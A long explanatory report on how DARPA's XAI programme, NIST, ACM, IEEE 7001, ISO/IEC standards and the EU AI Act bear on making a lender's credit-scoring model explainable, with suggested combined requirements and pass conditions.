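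Agencies have begun to write these conditions into their own rules. In May, a Department of Energy (2026) letter made the memo mandatory purchasing policy for the whole department, with documentation standards and contractual safeguards. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, so a vendor with a long contract can't assume the conditions will last.

Almost everything on the memo's list is transparency in the ISO/IEC sense, meaning information about the system, and nothing on it is an explanation of an individual output. The memo also wouldn't cover a scoring model like our lender's, even if a federal loan programme bought it, unless the product contained an LLM. Two broader OMB memos from April 2025 cover federal use and purchase of AI in general. They require agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their effects and, where appropriate, give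 affected people a human review and a chance to appeal.

Outside groups have asked for more. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the government should prioritize interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. In Lawfare, a member of a civil society group calls for meaningful transparency about data sources, training and safeguards, and doubts that the administration applies its neutrality rule consistently.

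### How DARPA's Explainable AI programme worked

DARPA launched its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in May 2017 and planned to run it for four years. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme as intended for end users who depend on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to those users, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. This is broader than the ISO/IEC definition, which covers only the reasons for a system's behaviour.

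Eleven teams built systems, each combining an explainable model with an interface for presenting the explanations. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. The builders followed three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains it to produce explanations. In an example from DARPA's programme update, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shows a system that labels a picture as a downy woodpecker and gives the bird's black and white colouring and red-spotted crown as its reasons.
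- Interpretable models replace the network with a technique that learns a more readable structure, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
- Model induction leaves the original model alone. It feeds in varied inputs, observes the outputs, and builds a simpler model that approximates the original.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate techniques tend to be the least explainable, and hoped to improve explainability without losing much accuracy. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they label "notional", meaning it shows an expected pattern rather than measured data. The graph is therefore not evidence that a readable credit model must be less accurate.

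The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst has to weed out false alarms from the recommendations of a system that searches large collections of video, images and text. In autonomy, an operator reviews how an autonomous system behaved on past missions and decides which future tasks to give it. Three teams worked on both, three only on autonomy and five only on analytics. A loan officer deciding whether to accept a score is in much the same position as the analyst.

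Gunning and Aha accept that no automatic measurement can show whether an explanation is effective, because effectiveness depends on how much the explanation helps people. The evaluation plan therefore had people perform tasks under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system but no explanations, and with a conventional state-of-the-art system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the last two shows the effect of changing the model, separately from the effect of explaining it.

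Evaluators could then ask users whether an explanation was clear and useful. They could test a user's mental model, her understanding of how the system works, for example by having her predict what it would do next. They could also check whether she performed the task better and whether her trust was appropriate. An explanation that leads a loan officer to accept a wrong score fails the test of appropriate trust, even if she likes it.

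### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's 2021 presentation of the results for DARPA, lists 10,800 who worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 whom researchers guided in person or by video call.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting them took mental effort, which could make people perform worse. Turek adds that the measures can change over time, so a good result on the first day may not last. These findings are reported without effect sizes and pool very different tasks, so they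 are more useful for deciding what to test than for setting numbers in a contract.

They suggest that a lender would be making a mistake by attaching a long explanation to every file. A loan officer gains little from reading one for an applicant with ten missed payments, and the reading takes attention away from borderline files. But she can't know in advance which scores are wrong, so the lender can't reserve explanations for those.

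In one project, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence. This raised its accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, and on birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. In another, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar example images. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is good evidence that they understood the algorithm, but not that they made better diagnoses.

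### What went wrong, according to two of the teams

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is a frank account by the team led by Charles River Analytics. The team first trained an agent to play the 1980s video game Amidar. It played about as well as a human and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. The researchers wanted explanations like "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there", but they couldn't produce any that made sense.

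After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the agent itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere, and each time its score fell sharply. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule, so the only reason to report for a move was that it had learned that move in that situation. Similarly, if small, irrelevant changes to a credit application move the score erratically, a better explanation method won't help, and the developer needs to fix the model first.

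In the team's next attempt, participants shared control of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI. The attempt failed because the AI's behaviour was too varied for a non-expert to learn in the hour or so available. For the final study, the researchers simplified the task and planted weaknesses in the AI. For example, it would stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

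Participants' own ideas about the AI were then the main obstacle. Some saw a few failures and dismissed it as terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail in that way. Many described the AI as scared or overwhelmed. Experimenters therefore walked participants through the interface and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. With that help, participants understood the AI better, performed better, and even positioned their own units to avoid triggering its weaknesses. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. However, these explanations came with coaching, so the result may not apply to people who get none, such as an applicant reading a refusal letter at home.

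Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University had similar trouble. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Each person got no explanation, a map of what the AI was attending to, a chart of the rewards it expected, or both the map and the chart. Only the group with both understood the AI significantly better than the group with no explanation. In every group, how well people predicted the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to another and showed no sign of improving with practice.

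The researchers concluded that people also needed a procedure for using explanations. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which participants say what they expect, watch what happens, and work out why it happened. People who followed the adapted procedure found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, with fewer false reports, than people who had the same explanations without it.

### What this gives someone who has to write a requirement

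The programme's most useful contribution is a way to test whether a system is explainable. A lender could require that loan officers identify a stated share of wrong scores with the explanation, and significantly more than without it. The requirement has to name the audience, the task, the time available and the training, because Druce and colleagues found that success depended on all of these. The results also give a reason not to accept user satisfaction as proof that an explanation works, since people may prefer explanations that don't help them.

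Few developers have followed the example. A later survey of the research literature found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI had validated their explanations with people, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn’t tested on humans*.

The programme established less about whether explanations match how the model works. None of its measures compares the two directly. Testing users' mental models does so indirectly, because a false explanation should lead users to wrong predictions, but only in the cases that evaluators test. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a paper by members of the programme's psychology team, cautions that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, so asking users whether they understand cannot replace testing them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that widely used tools still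 blur correlation and causation, and can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the predicted outcome. A lender therefore needs a separate requirement for fidelity.

Another limitation is that the two problem areas concerned analysts and operators, who can learn how a system behaves by using it over time. A loan applicant sees one decision, can't override it, and mostly wants to know what to do next, so the programme's findings are good evidence for designing the loan officer's screen but only weak evidence for designing the applicant's letter.

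### The successors

The Action Plan calls for a new DARPA-led research effort on interpretability, control and robustness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* lists the NSF and the Department of Commerce as partners. Much interpretability research now tries to trace what happens inside language models. According to Breaking Defense, the plan also has the Pentagon and other departments organise "AI hackathons" open to outside experts. *Trump’s Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the Action Plan also refers to a forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which would succeed the 2023 update.

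DARPA's AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do. This bears on one of the aims of the 2017 programme, which was to enable users to tell when a system will fail.

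## What professional principles and technical standards ask for

To judge whether its scoring model is explainable enough, a lender needs a document that sets requirements, which are conditions that a system either meets or doesn't. Standards usually mark requirements with the word "shall". Many documents from professional societies and standards bodies contain only guidance, which describes or recommends with words such as "should", "can" or "encouraged". A firm can disregard guidance without failing a requirement, so the lender can't use these documents to determine whether its model passes.

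### The ACM's statements

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society for computer scientists. In January 2017 its US policy council issued a Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability with seven principles: awareness of possible bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. In October 2022 the ACM's Technology Policy Council issued a statement on responsible algorithmic systems with nine principles, including new ones on maintaining systems and on whether an organisation is competent to run them.

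Both statements hold an organisation responsible for its algorithms' decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them, so a lender can't excuse a bad loan refusal by pointing to its model's complexity. The wording on explanation is much weaker: organisations are "encouraged" to explain the procedures their algorithms follow and the specific decisions they make. An auditor therefore couldn't fail a lender for never explaining anything.

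Auditability is easier to check than awareness of bias, for which no comparable test exists. Under this principle, organisations should record their models, data and decisions so that others can audit them when harm is suspected. For example, an auditor can pick a loan application refused last spring and check whether the lender has the applicant's data, the model version and the result. The auditor can also check whether the lender has a description of where the training data came from.

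The 2022 statement also distinguishes explanations from after-the-fact rationalisations that don't reflect how the system reached its conclusion. This distinction is similar to the honesty condition in the IEEE's definition of transparency.

### NIST's four principles

NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. Its principles apply to the system, whereas the ACM's mostly apply to the organisation that runs it.

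| Principle | What it asks | Can a system fail it as written? | What a tester would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Yes, by supplying none | Nothing |
| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | Not clearly | A named audience, a task and a pass mark |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works | Only in flagrant cases | A measure of fidelity and a threshold |
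| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output | Not clearly | Written operating conditions and a minimum confidence |

NIST's explanation principle is the least demanding of its principles and the only one that, as written, a system can clearly fail. It doesn't require an explanation to be correct or intelligible, so a letter that reads "your score was too low" would satisfy it.

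The other three become testable once somebody sets specific criteria for them. For "meaningful", the lender could require that eight out of ten test applicants can name the main reason for a refusal after reading the letter. Explanation accuracy is harder to test because it has no agreed measure. It is also separate from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can give a false explanation for a correct decision or accurately explain a wrong one.

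Knowledge limits, the least obvious of the four, concerns when a system should give no answer. NIST's example is a program that identifies birds. It should decline to classify a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, and a photo of a bird too blurry for a confident answer. A lender could test this by submitting applications from people who have just moved from abroad and have no local credit history. If the developers didn't design the model for such people, it should refer them to a loan officer instead of producing a score.

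NIST also considered how well people meet the same principles, and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. A loan officer wouldn't necessarily give an applicant a more accurate explanation than a model would.

### How IEEE 7001 turns transparency into levels

IEEE 7001-2021 was an attempt to set requirements, after others had written principles. IEEE published it in March 2022 and makes it available free of charge (IEEE, 2022). It applies to software as well as to physical systems such as robots, and Winfield and colleagues list loan recommendation systems among the software it covers.

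The standard has a separate scale for each of its five stakeholder groups, from users to lawyers and expert witnesses, so a high level for one group doesn't raise the result for another. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Every level from 1 upwards is a requirement, and the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably has the required property, with no partial credit.

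The working group set level 1 to match what well-designed systems of the time already had or could easily add. Each higher level was more demanding, and some depended on research that was still going on.

The levels for users are the easiest to compare across versions. The middle column below comes from Winfield and colleagues, who abridged a draft of the standard in 2021 and gave the levels for robots only. The right-hand column gives the wording of a later draft, from August 2021. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) used this later draft in a study of system designers and found no significant differences between it and the published standard on the points studied.

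| Level | Users: 2021 abridgement, robots only | Users: August 2021 wording, all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity, on request |
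| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation, on request |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The biggest change is that level 5 now has a definition. The later wording is also broader, because it has to cover software as well as robots. In the abridged version, the user levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the interactive guide of level 2 without the manual of level 1.

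In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now fluently answer either question within seconds. It is harder to meet the standard's condition that the information be honest, because a plausible answer may be unrelated to what the system did.

The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. The right-hand column below translates them for a credit model and isn't part of the standard.

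| Level | Accident investigators: 2021 abridgement, robots only | Possible equivalent for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No record |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback | A copy of the application as the lender received it |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with date and time | A log of the inputs, the score and any override by a loan officer, with date and time |
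| 3 | As level 2, in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions | The same in a standard format, plus the decision to approve, refuse or refer |
| 4 | As level 3, plus the reasons for those decisions | The same, plus the factors that produced the score |
| 5 | As level 4, plus tools for visualising the log | The same, plus software for replaying a case |

The important step for the lender is from level 3 to level 4. Below level 4, an investigator can find out what happened to an application but has to work out why afterwards, possibly from a model the lender has since replaced. The wording for users changed before publication, and the wording for investigators may have changed too, so anyone who puts one of these levels in a contract should copy it from the final standard.

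### Assessing an existing system: the robot toy

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment determines which levels an existing system reaches, and a System Transparency Specification sets the levels a new system must reach.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the transparency assessment with RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear. It talks to children through a chatbot in the cloud, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found several hazards, including that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares about her, and that hackers might get access to it. It also found that the bear kept no log of events, which would make accidents nearly impossible to investigate. Winfield and colleagues therefore assume in the transparency assessment that the manufacturer has added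 a recorder.

| Group | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents covering use, risks, hacking and deletion of personal data; an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or wakes it |
| Certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys; descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it |
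| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log of inputs, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can obtain |

With these scores, a parent can read how the bear generally behaves but can't ask it why it has just said something upsetting, which would require level 3. After an accident, an investigator can see what the bear sensed and did, but not what it decided or why, which would require levels 3 and 4. Without the added recorder, the bear would have scored 0 for investigators.

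The evidence for an IEEE 7001 assessment consists almost entirely of documents and features that exist. Assessors don't have to check whether a parent understands the manual, or whether a child who has seen the online guide still believes that the bear loves her. The assessment is therefore better at showing that something is missing than at showing that what is there works. The evaluators in DARPA's programme tested what users understood, which takes longer but comes closer to the purpose of an explanation.

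### Specifying a new system

The example for the other procedure is nextVac, a fictional maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company visits these places and talks to staff. It then writes the transparency specification, drafts a product design from it, and assesses the design for ethical risks. If the assessment finds problems, nextVac repeats the process.

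The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. Its reasons for not going higher are that the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which it indicates with lights and sounds, so users don't need a "why" function, and that it doesn't learn, so with so few behaviours investigators don't need logged reasons.

A lender that applied the same reasoning to its credit model would reach the opposite conclusion for investigators. It would have reason to choose level 4, because the model combines many inputs in ways that nobody can easily follow and retraining changes it every few months. Perhaps the most useful habit to take from this example is writing down why a higher level is unnecessary, since that gives a regulator or a customer a specific reason to dispute.

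A credit scoring scenario in one of the standard's annexes treats loan applicants as the users. According to Schor and colleagues, the scenario recommends levels 1 to 3. An applicant would get general information, interactive material and, on request, a brief explanation of the decision on her application. Loan officers are also users and have different needs, so a lender should set levels for each group separately.

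### What counts as compliance

In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A lender could publish a short guide to its scoring model, keep no logs, show certifiers nothing, and still comply. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading and want firms to report the full set of results instead, but nothing prevents a firm from leaving those results out of a sales brochure.F​or this reason, "compliance with IEEE 7001" is a very weak contract requirement, whereas "level 3 for applicants and level 4 for investigators" is a substantial one.

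The standard also doesn't specify which levels are adequate for a given system. Winfield and colleagues leave this to an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommend the British standard BS 8611. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. They hoped others would write more precise versions for particular fields, such as healthcare or autonomous vehicles. IEEE lists no further active projects from the working group.

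### Whether the levels are really pass or fail

The approach depends on two assessors giving the same answer about the same system. Schor and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will. In late 2021 they surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one level, from 1 to 3, in one of two scenarios from the standard, either credit scoring or online video moderation.

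Four of the 22 found the level they were shown appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven found it inappropriate. Over half thought the levels lacked the information a designer needs to implement them. One engineer concluded that he couldn't say whether he had provided "accessible information", as level 1 requires, without first knowing who the users were, what they needed to know, and whether any had a disability.

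The credit scenario fared worse, as all 11 people who discussed it found the recommended level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. One objected that level 1 doesn't show an applicant how to improve her score, so the information would mainly serve to justify the company. Level 4 would help her more, because she could ask what would happen if she had less debt, but the scenario doesn't recommend it. The engineer pointed out that a malicious developer with three or four true reasons for a refusal could give the most offensive one and still satisfy the wording.

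The levels also don't get steadily harder, at least in the opinion of the people surveyed:

- level 2 was difficult to provide according to 16 of 32 respondents
- level 3 according to 11 of 31
- level 4 according to 12 of 31
- level 5 according to 26 of 32.

A vendor that offers level 3 hasn't necessarily done more work than one that offers level 2.

The sample was small, mostly European, and partly drawn from the lead researcher's own contacts. Participants saw only short extracts from the standard, and none took part as a loan applicant. The study is weak evidence about what would help applicants, but it shows that experienced people can read the same level and disagree about what would satisfy it. A lender can address this by adding its own acceptance test to each level it specifies. For level 3, for example, it could require that every refused applicant can obtain the main factors in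 their score within a minute, in plain language, and that these factors match the log.

### What the two ISO/IEC documents add

ISO/IEC TS 6254, from September 2025, is guidance on choosing methods of explanation. ISO/IEC describe it as a non-exhaustive list of approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulatory requirements. It covers a system's whole life, from conception to retirement, and sorts methods by several properties:

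- what the audience needs, including its expertise and how complete and deep the explanation should be
- the form, such as numbers, pictures, text or examples
- the technical approach, such as post hoc analysis or a model that people can read directly
- practical constraints, such as whether a method works for many kinds of model.

A lender could use these properties to choose an explanation for each audience. An applicant would get a short text about her own case, while a developer looking for errors would be better off with numbers on thousands of cases. The specification helps the lender choose but doesn't set a minimum score for the chosen explanation.

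The specification separates two meanings of "black box", which is especially useful to a lender that buys its model. A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one that isn't interpretable in itself. A vendor's scoring service may be a closed box to the lender even if it uses a simple points table, and the lender could solve this by negotiating access. A large neural network is opaque even to developers who have every file, so better access wouldn't help.

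ISO/IEC 12792, from November 2025, is about transparency and works as a vocabulary for disclosures. It names and defines items of information at four levels:

| Level | Examples of items | What the lender might disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | How the model affects people seeking credit |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging | That the model is for personal loans and not for mortgages |
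| Model | Type of technology, procedure for building it, data used | How often staff retrain the model |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases, preparation, maintenance | Which years of past loans the data covers |

With a shared vocabulary, the lender can ask several vendors for "functional limitations" and "precluded uses" as the standard defines them, and compare the answers. This prevents a common purchasing problem, in which the lender asks for "the limitations" and gets a paragraph of legal disclaimers. The lender still has to decide which items to demand and who should receive them. An auditor could not use either the international standard or the technical specification to judge whether the lender's explanations are good enough.

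CEN and CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the European edition, with identical text. CEN and CENELEC are the European bodies that write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their members had to adopt it as a national standard by May 2026 and withdraw any conflicting ones. Adoption doesn't oblige a lender to use the standard or create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, which would require the Commission to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

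### The European drafts, and their changing numbers

The standards that could create this presumption for logging, transparency and human oversight are drafts numbered prEN 18229. Their part numbers have changed, so an older article about "Part 2" may be about something else.

Part 1 originally covered all three subjects, as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* shows, and Part 2 was about accuracy and robustness. By March 2026 there was a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026). The committee has since given each of the three subjects its own part:

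| Part | Subject now | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry opened on 28 May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry in Germany ended on 7 October |

During an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on a draft. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives February 2025 as the due date for the logging part, so that part reached enquiry more than fifteen months late. The date for human oversight comes from the German institute DIN's notice of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three parts as under development, but lists EN 18286, on quality management for the AI Act, without draft status.

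ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, is further along than its European counterpart. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached the final draft stage. Once published, it could provide the kind of standard log that IEEE 7001 requires for investigators at level 3.

The enquiry drafts deserve more attention than drafts usually do because the first published standards may be very close to them. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, and that they will then deal with the comments in the next version. After publication, the European Commission reviews whether it can cite the standards (*General FAQ*). A lender can use the drafts to plan, but following them doesn't yet give it any legal protection.

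The transparency part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* will contain both requirements and guidance, according to its scope statement. A lender will therefore have to check whether each clause uses "shall" or "should" before treating it as a requirement. The statement also describes the intended readers as mainly organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which the AI Act calls providers. The deployer has the duty to explain a decision to the applicant, so even the finished standard may be of limited help with her letter.

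## Where the requirements overlap, where they conflict, and how to combine them

A lender that works through the laws and standards one at a time will describe the same model several times in different words. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, give some idea of how much of that work it could do once. They compared seven documents from 2019 to 2024:

- the AI Act
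- the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group
- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems
- ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary
- VDE SPEC 90012, from the German electrical engineering association, on describing how trustworthy a system is
- a design guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS
- IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns during system design.

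IEEE 7000 is easy to confuse with IEEE 7001, the transparency standard with levels, which was not in the comparison.

### What the seven documents share

The comparison used 24 criteria. One was whether the document defines transparency, and the others concerned the stage of the system's life, the information and the audience. At least two researchers rated each document yes, no or unclear on each criterion, counting a clear implication as a yes. If they disagreed, at least five researchers, including the original two, discussed the rating and recorded it as "unclear" unless they all agreed. An "unclear" rating, though meant to describe the document's wording, can therefore also reflect unresolved disagreement among the raters.

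| Subject of the criterion | Yes | Unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development stage; operation stage; training data; information suited to the audience; users as an audience | All 7 on each | | |
| Code, algorithms or models | 6 | IEEE 7000 | |
| Explanation of a particular output | 6 | | IEEE 7000 |
| Use of personal data | 6 | Expert group | |
| Intended purpose | 6 | | VDE |
| Affected non-users as an audience | 6 | | ISO/IEC 22989 |
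| Predictable consequences | 5 | VDE | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Telling users that the system uses AI | 5 | IEEE 7000 | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Operators as an audience | 5 | Expert group, ISO/IEC 22989 | |
| Developers and their partners as an audience | 5 | Expert group | OECD |
| Definition of transparency | 4 | OECD, VDE, Fraunhofer | |
| Limits and failure modes | 4 | OECD, VDE, IEEE 7000 | |
| Requirements limited to the state of the art | 4 | VDE | ISO/IEC 22989, OECD |
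| Specific audiences defined | 4 | VDE | ISO/IEC 22989, IEEE 7000 |
| Testers and auditors as an audience | 4 | ISO/IEC 22989, IEEE 7000 | OECD |
| Trained weights or features | 3 | VDE | Expert group, AI Act, IEEE 7000 |
| Business interests | 3 | ISO/IEC 22989, OECD | AI Act, VDE |
| Regulators as an audience | 2 | ISO/IEC 22989 | Expert group, OECD, Fraunhofer, IEEE 7000 |
| Retirement of the system | 1 | OECD, VDE | Expert group, AI Act, Fraunhofer, IEEE 7000 |
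| Makers of downstream applications as an audience | 1 | Expert group, Fraunhofer | ISO/IEC 22989, OECD, VDE, IEEE 7000 |

The AI Act has 21 yes ratings, more than any other document, so an EU lender can use it as the basis of a combined list. The Act's three gaps are trained parameters, business interests and retirement. Retirement matters to a lender because an applicant may challenge a refusal after the lender has replaced the model. ISO/IEC 22989 is the only document with a clear yes for retirement, but it proposes no concrete measures.

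A yes means only that a document addresses a subject; the requirement may still be lax or hard to check. Genovesi and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge that they used some discretion in the ratings. Their text describes the OECD as an exception on the development and operation stages, but their table gives it a yes for both. They conclude that no two of the documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency. *Transparent AI* (2025), a wider review of regulations, finds that they agree on stricter transparency for riskier uses, on human oversight and on individual rights, but rarely define clearly what counts as a sufficient explanation.

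### A map from legal articles to checks

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to turn the Act into steps an assessor can carry out. They grouped its obligations under 11 requirements, divided these into 48 smaller ones, and attached 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which checks a process or document, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Each targets one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product.

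Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. Transparency has eight activities, including checks for model cards, dataset descriptions and plain language, and two of them are tests. One verifies that the system explains its outputs with a recognised technique. The other checks for saliency maps, which highlight the important regions of an input and are mainly useful for images. That leaves one transparency test for a credit model, and it sets no minimum accuracy for the explanation.

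The map also doesn't cite Article 26(11), on telling people that a high-risk system is in use, or Article 86, on explaining a decision to them. Its closest activity to these checks whether users can report problems or contest outcomes. The worked example doesn't cover them either, because it detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles and its explanations are for engineers. The map is a good checklist for the provider's file, but a lender has to add the notices and explanations for applicants.

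### One set of requirements for the credit model

To combine the documents' requirements, the lender can list each piece of information once for each recipient and then find the strictest demand on it. The demands in the table below come from the sources listed there, but the sample sizes and pass marks are suggestions, since the sources mostly don't specify them.

| Information | Recipient | Sources | Evidence for the strictest demand | Pass condition |
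|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a model helps to decide | Applicant | AI Act, Article 26(11); GDPR, Article 13 | The notice, and a record of when each applicant saw it | All 50 sampled applicants saw it before submitting their data |
| How the scoring works in general | Applicant | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A plain description, checked against the current model | 8 of 10 test readers can name the main kinds of data used |
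| Main reasons for a refusal | Refused applicant | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Article 15; Regulation B; IEEE 7001, user level 3 | The letter, and the logged factors behind the same score | In all 50 sampled letters, the reasons are the largest adverse factors in the log; 8 of 10 test readers can name the main one |
| What a score means and when it is unreliable | Loan officer | AI Act, Article 13; NIST's knowledge limits | The instructions, and a user test with and without them | Officers find significantly more planted errors with the instructions |
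| Purpose, design choices, data, accuracy by group | Authority | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV; ISO/IEC 12792 for the vocabulary | A technical file with signed test reports | A second team reproduces the reported accuracy to within one percentage point |
| What happened to an application, and why | Auditor | AI Act, Article 12; IEEE 7001, investigator level 4; ACM | A log of inputs, model version, score, factors and any override | Rerunning 50 logged cases gives the same scores and factors |
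| Who can review the decision | Refused applicant | GDPR, Article 22; OECD; ACM | A named contact, and records of completed reviews | Every sampled request reached someone with the power to change the outcome |

The strictest requirements often come from more than one source. For the refusal letter, an EU lender's duty comes from Article 86 and the GDPR, but Regulation B sets the strictest condition on accuracy. Regulation B doesn't bind a lender that operates only in the EU, but such a lender can meet its condition with little extra work once the log exists.

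The same log can help meet several requirements. If each entry holds the items in the table, the log supports the record-keeping that Article 12 requires and the audits that the ACM recommends. It also meets IEEE 7001's level 4 for investigators, at least in the draft wording, if the lender uses a standard format. Each entry also supplies the facts for the applicant's letter. Without the log, the lender would struggle to prove months later that its letter was right, although *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* doesn't require an event recorder because a system can give explanations without one.

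The log entry can't replace the letter. It might list 40 inputs with a numerical contribution for each, which would be accurate but probably not usable by an applicant. An auditor with only the letter couldn't check whether the two reasons it gives were the largest of the 40 contributions. The lender should therefore generate two separate documents from the same record.

### Disclosure against security, privacy and trade secrets

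Explanations can leak information. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three attacks that can exploit them:

- In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. For our lender, that could reveal that someone once borrowed from it.
- In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs missing information about a person, such as her income.
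- In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of the model from its answers, which could give a competitor the vendor's main asset.

The lender can use privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what outputs reveal about the underlying data. If such a technique alters the explanation, the lender has to check the explanation's fidelity again. A simpler measure is to restrict access, so that the applicant gets the reasons for her own refusal but only auditors and authorised staff can open the full log. The number of explanations probably matters too. An attacker can learn very little from one letter but could learn a good deal from an online tool that explains any number of invented applications, so the lender should cap the tool's use.

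Privacy law also limits the log itself. An auditor would like the lender to keep everything, but the GDPR's principles of data minimisation and storage limitation require it to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Buscemi and colleagues handle this with a retention and deletion policy. In such a policy, the lender could set a separate period for each field, starting from the AI Act's six-month minimum, and state which complaint or audit justifies anything longer.

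Trade secrets are harder, because the vendor has a financial interest in refusing disclosure. Genovesi and colleagues checked whether documents acknowledge that business interests may conflict with transparency, and judged that the AI Act does not. Article 78 of the Act does require authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, so secrecy is a weak reason for withholding documentation from them. When an applicant asks for information that the lender calls secret, the EU's Court of Justice leaves it to the data protection authority or court to balance their interests. A purchase contract should therefore specify what the vendor will disclose to the lender, its auditor and its regulator.

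### Complete explanations and understandable ones

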